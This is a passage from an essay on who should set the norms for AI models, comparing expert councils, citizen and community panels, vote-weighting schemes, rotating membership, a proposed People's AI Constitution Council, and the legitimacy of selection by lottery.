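One response is to divide the work. The political philosopher Thomas Christiano has argued that citizens should choose a society's aims, while experts and officials work out how to achieve them. OpenAI's council partly reverses this division, because the company asked experts to help define what healthy interactions with AI look like. How much solitude or dependence a good life allows is a question about aims. A psychologist's answer is better informed than other people's, but it has no more authority.

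Aims and means are hard to separate, however. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists can't avoid value judgments, because how much evidence they need before accepting a claim depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. A clinician who tells a developer that a certain message indicates a suicide risk has already decided how many false alarms are acceptable.

Experts can avoid making that decision for everyone by reporting the trade-off. OpenAI estimates that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or 1,500 in every million, have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. In every million users, a cautious detector that finds 60 per cent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else would reach 900 people at risk and interrupt about 1,000 who are not. A more sensitive detector that finds 90 per cent and wrongly flags 1 per cent would reach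 1,350 and interrupt about 10,000, which is about 20 more unnecessary interruptions for each additional person reached.

Engineers can measure these rates, and clinicians can say how an unwanted interruption affects people and how often a timely one helps. A citizen panel can then decide whether 20 is too many. Its answer might depend on the kind of interruption, since showing a helpline number does the user very little harm, but alerting a parent may do a teenager a lot. The panel would need to hear from people who have experienced both.

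Somebody also has to choose the experts who inform the panel. At the consensus conferences that the Danish Board of Technology began holding in 1987, a panel of about 15 ordinary people wrote the questions, helped choose the experts who would answer them, questioned those experts in public and wrote the final report. An AI developer could copy this at modest cost. If the panel's aim proved technically impossible, such as a detector that misses nobody and raises almost no false alarms, the experts would present the closest feasible options and let the panel choose again.

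## Panels drawn from affected communities

A citizen panel can match the population exactly and still make a bad decision for a small group. Suppose 100 members vote on whether a model should refuse to describe faces in photographs. A ban gives each of the 98 sighted members a little more privacy, worth 1 point on a common scale of well-being. Each of the two blind members loses 60 points, because they use the model every day to find out who is in a picture. If everyone votes in their own interest, the ban passes by 98 to 2, even though the blind members lose 120 points in total and the sighted members gain only 98.

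Votes show which side members are on, but not how much they stand to lose. A larger panel would not help, since blind people would still be 2 per cent of it. Discussion might help, because some sighted members would oppose the ban once they understood how it harmed blind people. But a random panel may contain nobody who can explain that harm, and a lone blind member may say little.

On a community panel of 30 blind people, someone would certainly explain what they need from a model that describes photographs of people. The members would also disagree in ways that a single spokesperson might not think to mention. Some might want the model to name well-known people, while others might only want to know whether a face is smiling. A developer who spoke only to the director of one charity would probably hear just one of these positions. But the panel shouldn't settle the matter alone, because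 the decision could also harm the people in the photographs.

### Which groups count, and how much

An organiser therefore has to decide which groups count, and how much weight each gets, before anybody votes. The political theorist Robert Goodin (2007) pointed out that if everyone a decision might affect should have a say, nearly everyone should have a say in nearly everything. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey (2010) proposed giving people power in proportion to their stakes. Each blind member in the example would then have 60 votes, and the ban would fail by 120 to 98. But somebody has to estimate the stakes, and every group has a reason to exaggerate its own.

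Letting the public decide how much each group's votes count doesn't avoid the problem, because a majority that can outvote a small group on a rule can also outvote it on the weights. In Anthropic's 2023 experiment with a public constitution, Caputo notes, the two opinion groups strongly disagreed about whether an AI should "prioritize the needs of marginalized communities".

Organisers sometimes consult people who know about a group instead of the group itself. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), a study of a city's public register of algorithms, consulted municipal staff, an ombudsman and civil society organisations, partly because they understood how such systems affect citizens. This is a sensible way to find people who can discuss a register, but an ombudsman mostly learns about the people who complain. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) considers what meaningful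 participation would require for people with only an indirect relationship to an AI system, which would include a tenant whose landlord uses a chatbot.

### A food charity's voting models

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) made both decisions for 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit that finds volunteers to drive surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. Its staff chose the recipients by hand, and 20 per cent of the recipient organisations got 70 per cent of the donations. Sending food to the nearest organisation saves volunteers time but can leave out the people who need food most, because donors are often in wealthier areas.

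The researchers spent a year building an algorithm that would recommend recipients:

1. Each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary organisations, which differed in distance, local poverty, time since the last donation and other factors, and chose which should get the food.
2. Software found the weights on these factors that best explained the person's choices. An organisation's score is the sum of its factors multiplied by those weights.
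3. Participants could also write their own scoring rules. Of the 15 who completed every session, ten thought the learned model represented them better and five preferred their own rules.
4. For each donation, everyone's model ranks all the eligible organisations, and a Borda count combines the rankings. With m organisations, a first place earns m − 1 points, a second place m − 2, and so on down to 0.
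5. A member of staff sees the 12 organisations with the most points and makes the final choice.

The final algorithm contained 23 models, from three staff members, eight recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors. All but one of the participants the researchers asked thought that a group's weight should depend on its role. On average, they gave staff 46 per cent of the votes, recipient organisations 24, volunteers 19 and donors 11. Each group's votes were divided equally among its members, so each staff member had about 15 votes out of 100 and each recipient organisation had 3.

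These weights only partly follow stakes. Donors got the least weight, even from donors themselves, because their involvement ends when the food leaves their premises. The charity's staff got the most because they understood the whole operation, which is a reason to trust their judgment but has little to do with how much they stand to lose. The people who ate the food had no votes. Lee and colleagues explain that the charity had no contact details for these people, who also knew little about how the food reached them, so staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them.

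A small change in the weights can change who gets a donation. Suppose the choice is between a nearby pantry, a church and a distant shelter. Staff rank them in that order, and recipient organisations rank them in reverse. Volunteers and donors put the shelter first, the pantry second and the church last.

| Votes for staff, recipients, volunteers, donors | Pantry | Church | Shelter |
|---|---|---|---|
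| 46, 24, 19, 11 | **122** | 70 | 108 |
| 42, 28, 19, 11 | 114 | 70 | **116** |
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 100 | 50 | **150** |

With the charity's weights, the pantry gets the food even though three of the four groups prefer the shelter. Moving four votes out of 100 from staff to recipient organisations is enough to reverse the result. Changing the counting method would also reverse it, since the shelter would win a straight vote between the two by 54 to 46 with the original weights. The shelter loses the Borda count because staff rank it last, while volunteers and donors rank the pantry second.

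The researchers tested the algorithm on records of 1,760 past donations. On a scale where 0 means that every organisation gets the same number of donations and 100 means that one gets them all, inequality fell from 68 to 42. The median trip shortened from 6.15 to 5.5 miles, and the median poverty rate in the areas that received food rose from 18.3 to 21.6 per cent. Choosing recipients at random would have reduced inequality further, to 32, so the more even spread may come only from replacing the staff's habits. The shift towards poorer areas is better evidence that the participants' values had an effect. But an algorithm built from the three staff models alone might have produced similar results, and the researchers didn't test one.

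Participation also corrected the staff's assumption that volunteers cared most about short drives. Some volunteers' models gave just as much weight to need, and one staff member wondered whether she had only been hearing from the volunteers who minded long drives. A single volunteer representative could easily have confirmed her assumption.

*Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests a similar Borda count for AI systems assembled from many contributors' models, and mentions weighting decisions by contribution. The researchers assembled and ran their own test systems centrally, so both ideas remain proposals. Weighting by contribution would give a hospital with a lot of useful data more say than a patient whom the system might harm but who may have contributed nothing.

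### Rules from four communities

*STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which Google DeepMind researchers applied a community-based approach to chatbots. They recruited 44 Americans in four groups: 12 women, 9 Latino people, 11 African Americans and 12 Southeast Asians. Each group had two 90-minute online discussions of chatbot conversations that the researchers had generated from themes suggested by hate speech experts. Participants rated each chatbot answer before and after the discussion and said what was wrong with it. Two researchers then turned the participants' comments into 38 rules, and outside experts checked that the rules reflected those comments.

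In one conversation, a user from rural Southeast Asia asks about scholarships, and the chatbot says that after five years as a software engineer they no longer count as underprivileged. A participant objected that this answer could discourage someone from applying. Comments like this led to a rule against assuming anything users haven't stated about themselves.

The researchers compared their rules with the rules developers had written for Claude, Meta's Llama 2 and Sparrow, an earlier DeepMind chatbot. The table shows each kind of rule as a share of its set.

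| Kind of rule | STELA | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | 11% | 30% | 38% | 73% |
| Impartiality | 21% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Helpfulness | 19% | 5% | 17% | 7% |
| Humility | 13% | 5% | 4% | 0% |

The differences are large, but the study's design probably explains some of them. To protect participants, the researchers left out the most toxic conversations, which gave people less reason to ask for rules against harm. The study also had no comparison group of other Americans. The public constitution from Anthropic's experiment also emphasised impartiality, so this preference may not be specific to marginalised groups.

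More specific rules are easier to attribute to the method. Latino participants didn't want the chatbot to call undocumented immigrants "illegal aliens", and African American participants wanted it not to infer race from skin colour. Developers could have thought of these rules themselves, but the three published sets suggest they were focused on other things.

Bergman and colleagues acknowledge that the process was not fully participatory or deliberative. Participants didn't write the rules or try to reach agreement, and experts rather than participants checked the wording. The researchers did ask the first panel in each group what was missing from the conversations and added its suggestions, so the second panel could fill gaps left by the first.

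### Choosing whose judgments a classifier follows

Developers can also change whose views count without convening a panel. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, built a system for deciding which online comments are toxic. An ordinary classifier learns the majority view of its raters, and 74 per cent of the raters in this dataset were white. Jury learning trains a model to predict how each rater would judge a new comment. A developer then fills 12 seats by specifying traits, for instance six women and four Black jurors. The system draws 100 juries that fit the description, averages the predicted ratings within each, and uses the median of those averages.

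The results support choosing a panel over a single spokesperson. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 4, an ordinary classifier's predictions differed from individual raters' scores by 0.90 on average. A model given the raters' groups but not their identities reduced the error to 0.81, and one that learned about each individual reduced it to 0.61. Group membership therefore accounts for less than a third of the improvement, and inferring a person's views from their race, gender or politics misses most of what makes them different.

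Sixteen people who moderate online communities designed juries with 2.9 times as many non-white members as the original data. These juries reversed the ordinary classifier's decision on about 14 per cent of comments, and reversals were more common where raters disagreed. This shows that the choice of jury affects decisions, but not that the new decisions were better for the groups with increased representation.

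Jurors in this system are predictions about people who once rated some comments. Those people can't hear one another's reasons or refuse to serve, and they may never learn that they were put on a jury. Gordon and colleagues warn that a developer could choose racist jurors, or use the jury to avoid blame for its own policy. They recommend publishing the jury's composition so that people can challenge it. The software can also find the smallest change in composition that would reverse a verdict. A developer that gives groups different weights could publish the same kind of information, such as the four votes that separated the pantry from the shelter.

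### Tests that communities define

Some newer projects ask communities to define good behaviour and then test models against those definitions. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) presents Samiksha, a test for health chatbots that draws on data from community members and combines their perspectives with those of experts. *MonitrLLM* (2026) provides a browser extension and self-hosted software that let communities evaluate models on their own tasks and by their own standards of success.

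The resulting standards can differ from what a developer would write. *Follow the Rules (or Not)* (2026) assesses AI-generated replies against 19 norms of online health communities. One norm is to use coded language, which a general rule about clarity might discourage. An AI model judges the replies, and it recognises some norms more reliably than others. Its F1 score, an accuracy measure from 0 to 1, is 0.94 for respecting anonymity but 0.70 for citing sources.

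This work takes time, and a developer can't do it for every topic. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) suggests a quicker first step, in which an AI model drafts the criteria and community members check them. If the draft differs a lot from how members see the subject, the developer should involve them more deeply. The check works only if the members consulted would notice the difference.

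### Who speaks for a community

Asking a community what it wants can make it seem more united than it is. *NORMCRAFT* (2026), which generates cultural norms for language models, warns that such norms can reinforce stereotypes or turn a common practice into an obligation. Its remedy is to let users explain their circumstances, contest a norm and decline advice based on it. Members of a group can also disagree about what to be called. *DisaBench* (2026), a framework for evaluating disability harms, cites research on whether people prefer "disabled people" or "people with disabilities".

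Researchers can also observe a community instead of asking its members. *Density-Guided Response Optimization* (2026) learns norms from the kinds of posts that an online community accepts, but acknowledges that these may still reflect the values of whoever holds power there. Moderators have already removed some posts, and people who disliked the norms may have left.

Organisers also tend to choose people who are easy to find. Bergman and colleagues picked their four groups partly because recruitment was feasible, and they required participants to be fluent in English. At 412 Food Rescue, the charity's staff emailed their contact list, and the researchers answered replies in the order they arrived. All but one of the participants were white, and 14 of the 16 who answered a survey had a degree.

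A community could choose its own panel, through its organisations or a vote among its members. This makes it harder for a developer to pick people likely to agree with it, but organisations have favourites too, and some community members don't belong to any. Combining nominations with a lottery would limit both problems. For instance, organisations of blind people could nominate half the panel, and a lottery among blind people who sign up could fill the rest. The panel should report its disagreements in enough detail for a developer to see whether they follow age, wealth or something else.

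### Participation as a token exercise

Consulting a community may benefit the developer more than the community. *RelAItionship Building* (2025) describes "participation washing", in which designers use participatory methods at the participants' expense and manufacture consent for decisions they made undemocratically. *FAccT-Checked* (2026) adds that a show of participation can leave existing authority unchanged, or even make it look more legitimate.

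In 1969 Sherry Arnstein arranged forms of participation on a ladder, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. She classed informing and consulting people as tokenism, because neither guarantees that anyone will act on what participants say. According to *Participatory AI* (2025), an analysis of recent work in the field found that most of it informs or consults people without sharing control. Consultation can still be useful, as it was in correcting the belief about volunteers, but a developer shouldn't describe it as representation.

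How much a panel can change often depends on when it is consulted. *What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?* uses the assignment of pupils to schools to argue that collecting individual preferences can hinder social justice. If every school within reach is bad, a fairer way of ranking them won't give a child a good one. Similarly, the food charity's participants could influence which organisation got a donation, but the study didn't ask them whether the charity should pay drivers to reach distant neighbourhoods. *The urban right to AI* (2026) concludes that in cities, participation has to begin when officials commission and buy a system, and can't consist only of feedback after it is in use.

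*Designing Speech Technologies for Australian Aboriginal English* (2025) describes a project in which researchers asked Aboriginal scholars to join an advisory committee before they had secured funding. The committee only advises, but the researchers also planned for an Indigenous team to screen every recording and erase culturally unsafe material, such as stories about specific people or trauma, before anyone shared the data.

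Participation also takes time and is sometimes distressing, as when a panel has to discuss hate speech. Lee and colleagues paid $10 an hour, while Bergman and colleagues paid $75. Even good pay doesn't make up for being ignored, and *The Right to AI* (2025) warns that repeated consultation without results can exhaust people's willingness to take part. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) proposes a ledger that would record people's participation and its influence on AI systems, even across several companies. This would make it easier to pay contributors and to notice when a company had repeatedly consulted the same community without changing anything.

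A right to refuse protects a community more than a record of its views does, but its scope should depend on the subject. A community should be able to withhold its members' time, its recordings and the use of its name. It has a weaker claim to veto a rule that also affects other people. If blind users could block any limit on describing faces, the people in the photographs would have as little say as blind users have on an ordinary citizen panel. In such cases, a developer could instead give the community a right to delay the rule and receive a written answer to its objections.

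### Communities with their own authorities

Some communities already have representatives who can decide for them. The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, adopted in 2007, recognises Indigenous peoples' right to take part in decisions that affect their rights, through representatives they choose by their own procedures. It also calls on states to consult them through their own institutions and seek their free, prior and informed consent. The declaration addresses states, not software companies, but *Lighting The Way For Those Not Here* (2026) describes how scholars and Indigenous advocates cite it to argue that communities should govern their own data.

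A researcher who recruits a panel could unintentionally bypass a community's own governing institutions. Suppose an Indigenous nation's council has decided that only certain people may tell some of its stories. A developer uses a survey company to recruit 12 members of the nation, and ten of them say that a chatbot may tell the stories to anyone. The panel might accurately reflect opinion in the nation, but it can't give permission on the nation's behalf.

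Several organisations already control how others use their data. *IKTRACE* (2026) reports that Te Hiku Media, a Māori tribal radio station, wrote its own licence for its language data and rejected companies' offers to buy its recordings. The Algonquian Dictionaries Project prohibits unauthorised data mining, and once demanded that AI repositories delete improperly extracted data.

A community with authority over its data can also agree to use AI on certain conditions. KĀʻEO, a Hawaiian-language assessment programme, has its own AI principles. *Bridging Psychometric and Content Development Practices with AI* (2025) describes how KĀʻEO staff worked with a commercial AI tool on the condition that nothing they entered was used to train models. An outside panel could have said whether Hawaiian speakers supported using the tool, but it couldn't have set or enforced that condition.

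Sometimes more than one body claims to speak for a community. When a company planned a gas pipeline across Wetʼsuwetʼen territory in Canada, elected councils signed agreements with it, while hereditary chiefs opposed the project and said the decision was theirs. In such a dispute, an AI developer can leave the contested material out of its models until the community has settled the question. It shouldn't deal with whichever side says yes, or convene a panel to decide between them.

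A panel is still useful alongside an official authority, especially for community members who have little influence in it, such as young people or those who live far from the community's land. They can say whether a chatbot mangles their language or gives them useless advice about local services. The developer should tell the authority about the panel before recruiting anyone, and ask it which questions the panel shouldn't answer.

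## Rotating membership

A developer that has consulted a panel of blind users about describing faces will have to decide whom to ask when it next rewrites the rule. It could go back to the same people, or it could rotate the membership, so that members serve for a fixed time and then make way for others. There are several ways to do this:

- A single seat can pass from group to group. EU governments take turns chairing the Council of the European Union for six months each. A developer could similarly give one outside seat to an organisation of blind people this year and to a teachers' union the next.
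- A panel can change all at once, with every member leaving on the same day.
- A panel can change in stages, so that newcomers always sit with people who already know the work. If everyone starts together, the first terms have to differ in length. The law on one US health advisory council, which FindLaw reproduces, allows first terms of one, two or three years, so that a third of the seats change each year from then on.

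### One seat shared by five groups

Suppose five equally large groups disagree about how freely a model may write sexually explicit fiction. On a scale from 0 (never) to 1 (whatever an adult asks for), they want the norm at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. In one arrangement, the groups take turns holding a single seat, and each sets the norm at its own ideal for a year. In the other, all five sit on a standing panel that chooses the median, 0.5. The table shows how far the norm is from each group's ideal, averaged over five years.

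| Group's ideal | Rotating seat | Standing panel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average | **0.40** | **0.30** |

The rotating seat is worse for the three moderate groups and no better on average for the two at the extremes. Each extreme group gets exactly what it wants for one year in five, but gets the opposite extreme in another. Some might still prefer that to never getting exactly what they want.

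The norm also swings from year to year. If the seat passes in order from the strictest group to the most lenient, the norm loosens a little each year for four years, then drops from 1 to 0 when the seat returns to the strictest group. A novelist who relied on the model in the fifth year would find it refusing everything in the sixth.

When five groups take turns holding a seat, each holds it for the same length of time, but four of them have no say in the decisions made in any given year. This matters most for rules that developers rarely review. If blind users are one of the five groups and a developer reviews its rule on faces once every five years, there is only a one in five chance that they hold the seat at the time.

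Replacing a whole panel causes less of this swinging, provided the panel is large. If organisers drew 101 people at random from these five groups, the panel's median would be 0.5 about 96 per cent of the time. With 11 people, it would be 0.5 about half the time.

Even large panels can contradict each other on a yes-or-no question that divides the public closely. When the population splits 55–45, two successive random panels of 101 reach opposite decisions about 26 per cent of the time, even though nobody in the population has changed their mind. If only a third of the members are replaced, this falls to roughly 16 per cent. After three such replacements, none of the original members are left, and the chance that the panel contradicts the original one is back to 26 per cent, unless the newcomers have learned from the members they joined.

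### Drawing new members to prevent capture

Rotation lets more people serve, but how much this matters depends on the size of the population. A panel of 100 with two-year terms would involve 1,000 Americans over 20 years, or about one adult in 270,000. In a community of 77,000 people, a new panel of 25 to 50 each year would involve between one in 150 and one in 77 residents over the same period, and many people would therefore know someone who had served.

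Rotation also makes a panel harder to capture. A company that wants a favorable rule can spend years cultivating a permanent delegate, but if the members rotate, it has to start again with each new panel. Frazier and Reddie (2026), in *The Government Is Choosing AI Models. Who Chooses Their Values?*, argue that "no one can pack a lottery", because each new draw contains partisans only in proportion to their numbers in the population.

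That holds if everyone drawn agrees to serve. When a lottery draws from volunteers, an organisation can improve its chances by getting many of its people to volunteer. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, draws the ten voting members of its nominating committee each year at random from volunteers who have recently taken part in its work. To limit any one organisation's influence, it allows no more than two of the ten to share a primary affiliation, usually an employer. Without the limit, a company whose staff made up 30 per cent of the volunteers would get at least three seats in about 62 per cent of draws, and a majority about once in 20 years.

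The nominating committee chooses people for about half of the IETF's leading posts, subject to another body's confirmation, but doesn't write standards. A new committee takes over the following year. Many of the leaders serve for two years, which provides continuity as the committee changes, and the previous committee's chair stays on as a non-voting adviser. An AI developer could similarly let a new randomly drawn panel choose each individual representative who negotiates with the company over its models' norms. The representative would have time to gain experience, and the company could not build relationships in advance with the people who choose a replacement.

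### Keeping what earlier members learned

South Korea's national health insurer used to recruit a new citizens' jury every year to advise on what it should cover. In 2017 it extended the term to two years. *Public Preferences in Resource Allocation for Insurance Coverage of Dental Implant Service* reports that this saved time and money on recruitment, and that discussions improved because jurors got used to the system. The study gives no measurements to support the claim about discussions, but it is plausible because jurors have to learn how insurance works.

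East Belgium, Belgium's small German-speaking region, tries to combine new members with experienced ones. In February 2019 its parliament set up a permanent Citizens' Council, which chooses topics for temporary citizens' assemblies. Niessen and Reuchamps, who helped to design the system, describe its original rules in *Institutionalising Citizen Deliberation in Parliament* (2020). Each assembly has 25 to 50 members chosen by lot and deals with one topic. The council has 24 members, drawn by lot from people who have already served on an assembly. Council members originally served for 18 months, with a third replaced every six months, and nobody could chair the council for longer than six months.

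The assemblies thus bring in new people, and the council keeps track of their recommendations and checks what happened to them. Membership took some time to rotate properly, partly because of the pandemic, according to *The Ostbelgien Model* (Velghe, Bottin and colleagues, 2025). A third of the council now changes after each assembly instead of at fixed dates, and Pesch reports for the Belgian broadcaster BRF that the parliament has matched council terms to the assemblies. Council members also do more than the original rules required. They regularly meet ministers to discuss earlier recommendations and sit in on parliamentary committees to make sure that politicians have understood the recommendations.

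New assemblies still lack some knowledge that long-serving members would have. Gebauer, Sautter and colleagues tracked the 44 recommendations of the first two assemblies, on care and inclusive education, in *Agenda-setting and Monitoring Citizens' Assemblies*. The authorities fully supported eight and partly supported 18, often after major changes. They rejected nine and said the other nine described something that already existed. They still responded positively to six of these last nine, for example by accepting that the existing service should be more visible, so the citizens had found a real problem. Gebauer and colleagues also blame the pandemic, which interrupted both assemblies and reduced attendance.

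Later groups can build on earlier ones. Carnegie UK's *The Ostbelgien Model* (2026) reports that an assembly proposed a partial ban on smartphones in schools in 2022, and that a later group argued for the total ban that took effect in 2025. The second group may have learned from how the first proposal worked out, or it may just have had stricter members. A developer whose second panel changed a rule set by the first would need to know which explanation is right, and could find out by asking the second panel why it made the change.

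### The people who stay

When members keep leaving, the staff know more than anyone else in the room. newDemocracy's *Eupen Model* (2019) shows that East Belgium's design relied on one full-time employee, the permanent secretary, to run the lotteries and prepare information. Under the original rules, the council appointed the moderator, suggested experts and set up a committee to compile briefings. In Carnegie UK's more recent summary, the secretary invites the experts and selects the moderator. The summary may simplify, but tasks do tend to shift to whoever is there every day. Staff capacity also limits how much a council can do. The original plan allowed up to three assemblies a year, but the parliament cut this to five per legislative term, about one a year, because following up several sets of recommendations at once was too much work.

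The German city of Aachen gives its staff even more responsibility. According to *Permanent citizens' assembly in Aachen*, a secretariat within the city administration supports the permanent assembly, ensures continuity and monitors the independence of the procedure. This means the staff have to protect the assembly from interference by their own employer. El Herfi, Kies and Paulis (2025) compared eight established European schemes in *Can Citizen Participation Be Institutionalised?*, a study for Luxembourg's parliament, and concluded that such schemes need a dedicated governing body. They found that East Belgium's scheme was the most firmly built into law and politics.

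The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises England's health service on which treatments to provide, set up a Citizens Council in 2002 without a legal footing. *NICE and Fair?* recounts that NICE did so because it recognised that it had "no particular legitimacy" to determine the public's social values. According to Participedia, the council's 30 members served for three years and met twice a year for three days, so a member who attended every meeting would have spent 18 days on the council. By contrast, *Appointments to advisory bodies policy and procedure*, which covers technology appraisal committees, lets chairs and members of standing committees serve for up to ten years in total.

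NICE set the council's questions and received its reports. The council had no say over individual treatments, and patients attacked it as a "toothless tiger" before it had met (Gulland, 2002, *NICE proposals for citizens council condemned by patients*). But its discussions helped NICE write a document on social value judgements in 2005, whose first edition contained 13 principles for the committees that assess treatments.

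*Public values and plurality in health priority setting* found no evidence that the council had met after 2015. It attributes this to NICE's weakening commitment to engaging with social values rather than to any failure by the council. NICE's methods had also changed, leaving less room for general principles. *Justice, Transparency and the Guiding Principles* describes how NICE gave its committees increasingly specific rules on ethically difficult cases, which limited their use of judgment. In December 2020 NICE proposed a replacement, NICE Listens, which would consult the public only when needed.

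Rotation probably made it easier for the council to end without protest. Once NICE stopped recruiting, the last members' terms would have run out within three years, leaving nobody in post to demand another meeting. East Belgium's system is harder to abandon because the law requires the parliament to keep organising it. Velghe and colleagues believe this requirement has secured the system's survival beyond the next elections.

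### A People's AI Constitution Council

The most detailed plan to give a rotating citizen panel power over model norms comes from Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas. In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (June 2026), he proposes a People's AI Constitution Council of 100 randomly selected Americans. They would serve for two years, after a three-month briefing on AI and on how constitutions shape models.

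The council would select three constitutions but not draft them. AI companies, research organisations and universities could submit candidates, and so could members of the public who gathered 100,000 electronic signatures. The federal government would then require companies to train their models on one of the three as a condition of certain contracts. Companies could ignore the council if they were willing to give up those contracts. The next council could keep, amend or replace the three constitutions.

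Frazier presents this as a sketch and does not mention staggered terms, so all 100 members would presumably leave together. The next council would then have to learn from documents why its predecessor had rejected a particular constitution. The people who remembered why would be at the AI companies, which submit constitutions every time, and at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests advanced models.

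CAISI would have a lot of influence over the council even though it would not select constitutions. It would probably play a central role in compiling and vetting the briefing material, alongside industry experts. It would also analyse the submissions, test models trained on them, and decide when new capabilities called for an early meeting, at which it could suggest amendments. Frazier and Reddie recognise a similar danger in their July proposal for public panels that set benchmarks for government AI, where they expect lay members in the most specialised fields to follow whichever expert framing is most persuasive. Their plan puts an appointed commission in charge. Its members would serve staggered six-year terms and could be removed only for cause, and no party could hold more than a bare majority of the seats. That would protect the commission's institutional knowledge when the president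 changes, but it would also create another group of insiders who outlast every panel.

Having three constitutions could reduce the swings between councils. In the five-group example, suppose the council approves norms at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. If every group could use a model trained on the norm closest to its ideal, the average distance would be 0.10. But the companies choose which constitution to adopt. If they all picked 0.75, the average distance would be 0.35, which is worse than with a single constitution at the median. A company might also have to retrain its models whenever a new council dropped the constitution they were trained on.

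### Two-year terms and frequent revisions

OpenAI published versions of its Model Spec dated February, April, September, October and December 2025, one about every two and a half months. At that rate, a company would revise its norms nine or ten times during a council's term, and the three-month briefing would last longer than the average version. Anthropic published a constitution in 2023 and replaced it in January 2026, with smaller changes in between. A two-year cycle suits Anthropic's pace much better than OpenAI's.

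If the three constitutions stayed fixed for two years, companies couldn't correct a rule that turned out to be harmful unless CAISI reconvened the council. If companies could make changes in the meantime, the models might follow rules the council never approved. One solution is for the council to settle contested principles, such as whether a model may help with targeted political persuasion, for its full term, and for companies to revise examples and technical details whenever they need to. A dozen council members could check each revision and call a full meeting if it altered a principle.

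Those members would need experience, which is a good reason to replace the council in stages. If 25 of the 100 seats changed every six months, at least 75 members would always have served for half a year or more, and as many people would serve over time as if the whole council were replaced at once. The government would have to run four briefings every two years instead of one, each for a quarter as many people. Experienced members could help teach newcomers, who would then not depend entirely on CAISI and the companies to understand what earlier councils had decided.

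## Whether a panel has the authority to replace delegates

The proposed People's AI Constitution Council would give 100 Americans chosen by lottery power over the norms for AI models. Even if the draw is fair and the members decide wisely, people who lose out under one of their rules can ask what right the members had to make it. A union delegate can answer that the union's members sent her, but a panel chosen by lottery needs a different answer.

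### Power by lottery

The philosopher Alexander Guerrero thinks people chosen by lot can have a better claim to power than politicians. In the opening of his 2014 paper "Against Elections", which the blog Equality by Lot (2014) reproduces, he calls lotteries a legitimate alternative to elections and a better one. He starts by arguing that elections make politicians accountable only if voters know what the politicians are doing and can judge whether it is good. Most voters know little about most policies. Industries with money at stake follow those policies much more closely and help fund campaigns, so politicians have good reason to please them.

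People chosen by lot need no campaign money and can't run for another term, so lobbyists have less to offer them. Guerrero would divide lawmaking among many single-issue legislatures, each with about 300 members serving three-year terms. As Boston Review's *Lottocracy* explains, members would first hear from experts, advocates, stakeholders and people from the community. Organisers might draw the experts at random from a database and admit advocates based on signatures and endorsements. An assembly of veteran members would oversee these choices. After these hearings, the legislature's members would deliberate and vote on legislation.

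Defenders of sortition also appeal to equality. Parker (2011) argues in *Randomness and Legitimacy in Selecting Democratic Representatives* that random selection expresses a democratic commitment to equality. Everyone has an equal chance of serving, but in a country as large as the United States that chance is tiny. Most people would never be selected and so would have no influence, whereas voters have a very small influence at every election.

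A stronger argument is that a panel resembles the population. *Lot and Democratic Representation* (Zakaras, 2010) quotes John Stuart Mill asking whether Parliament ever saw an issue with the eyes of a working man. Even well-meaning elites worry about different things from poor people. The political theorist Hélène Landemore adds that a varied group is better at solving problems. Her argument relies partly on Hong and Page's work, so the doubts about their model apply to it too.

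Lotteries don't keep lobbyists out altogether. A company that can't fund a member's campaign can try to get its own people onto the witness list, and a large budget makes signatures easier to collect. Boston Review also points out that Guerrero's criticisms apply best to countries like the United States, where each district elects one person. The case for lotteries is weaker against party-list systems, which give parties seats in proportion to their votes.

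### The case against

Landa and Pevnick (2020) observe in *Is Random Selection a Cure for the Ills of Electoral Representation?* that critics of sortition have mostly focused on competence. But a panel of very competent people could still lack authority.

Nobody outside the panel authorised its members. Someone on the losing side of a panel's decision had only a chance of being selected for the panel by lottery, whereas an election would have given them the same vote as everybody else and the opportunity to try to win next time.

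Nobody outside the panel can remove its members either. Although Zakaras accepts that elections are a blunt instrument, he describes the power to vote a government out as simple but momentous, because it makes officeholders at least minimally responsive to the public. Panel members can ignore public opinion without risking anything, and they leave when their term ends.

The philosopher Cristina Lafont also objects that people outside a panel have to defer to conclusions they didn't reach. This objection is hardest to answer when deliberation works well. Over the weekend of Meta's 2023 forum, American participants turned against letting chatbots use past conversations without telling people. Suppose a woman who stayed at home still supports the idea. If a developer adopts the participants' view, it asks her to defer to them because they resembled her before the weekend, even though they now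 disagree with her. She could read the briefing materials and change her mind, but then she would be following her own judgment rather than the panel's.

### Authorising the procedure

The most promising reply is that a public body can authorise a procedure without choosing the people who carry it out. Nobody votes for jurors, but a legislature decides how courts summon them, what they may decide and when a higher court may overturn their verdict. Voters who dislike the system can elect people to change it. East Belgium's parliament gave its citizens' assemblies a similar basis in law.

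A jury applies existing law to one case, whereas a panel on model norms writes general rules, so the law creating the panel would have to specify exactly which rules it may write. The organiser also has to follow the procedure that the legislature approved. If the law promises a random sample of citizens and 97 per cent of the people invited decline, the members have less authority than the law suggests.

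Voters' power to remove a delegate is harder to replace. Short terms, published reasons and dismissal for misconduct help, and an elected body can keep the power to overrule the panel. None of these is a way to punish a member for poor judgment. But freedom from punishment also protects members from lobbyists, and many countries protect judges for the same reason. Even with elected delegates, voters have little power to punish one who isn't standing again.

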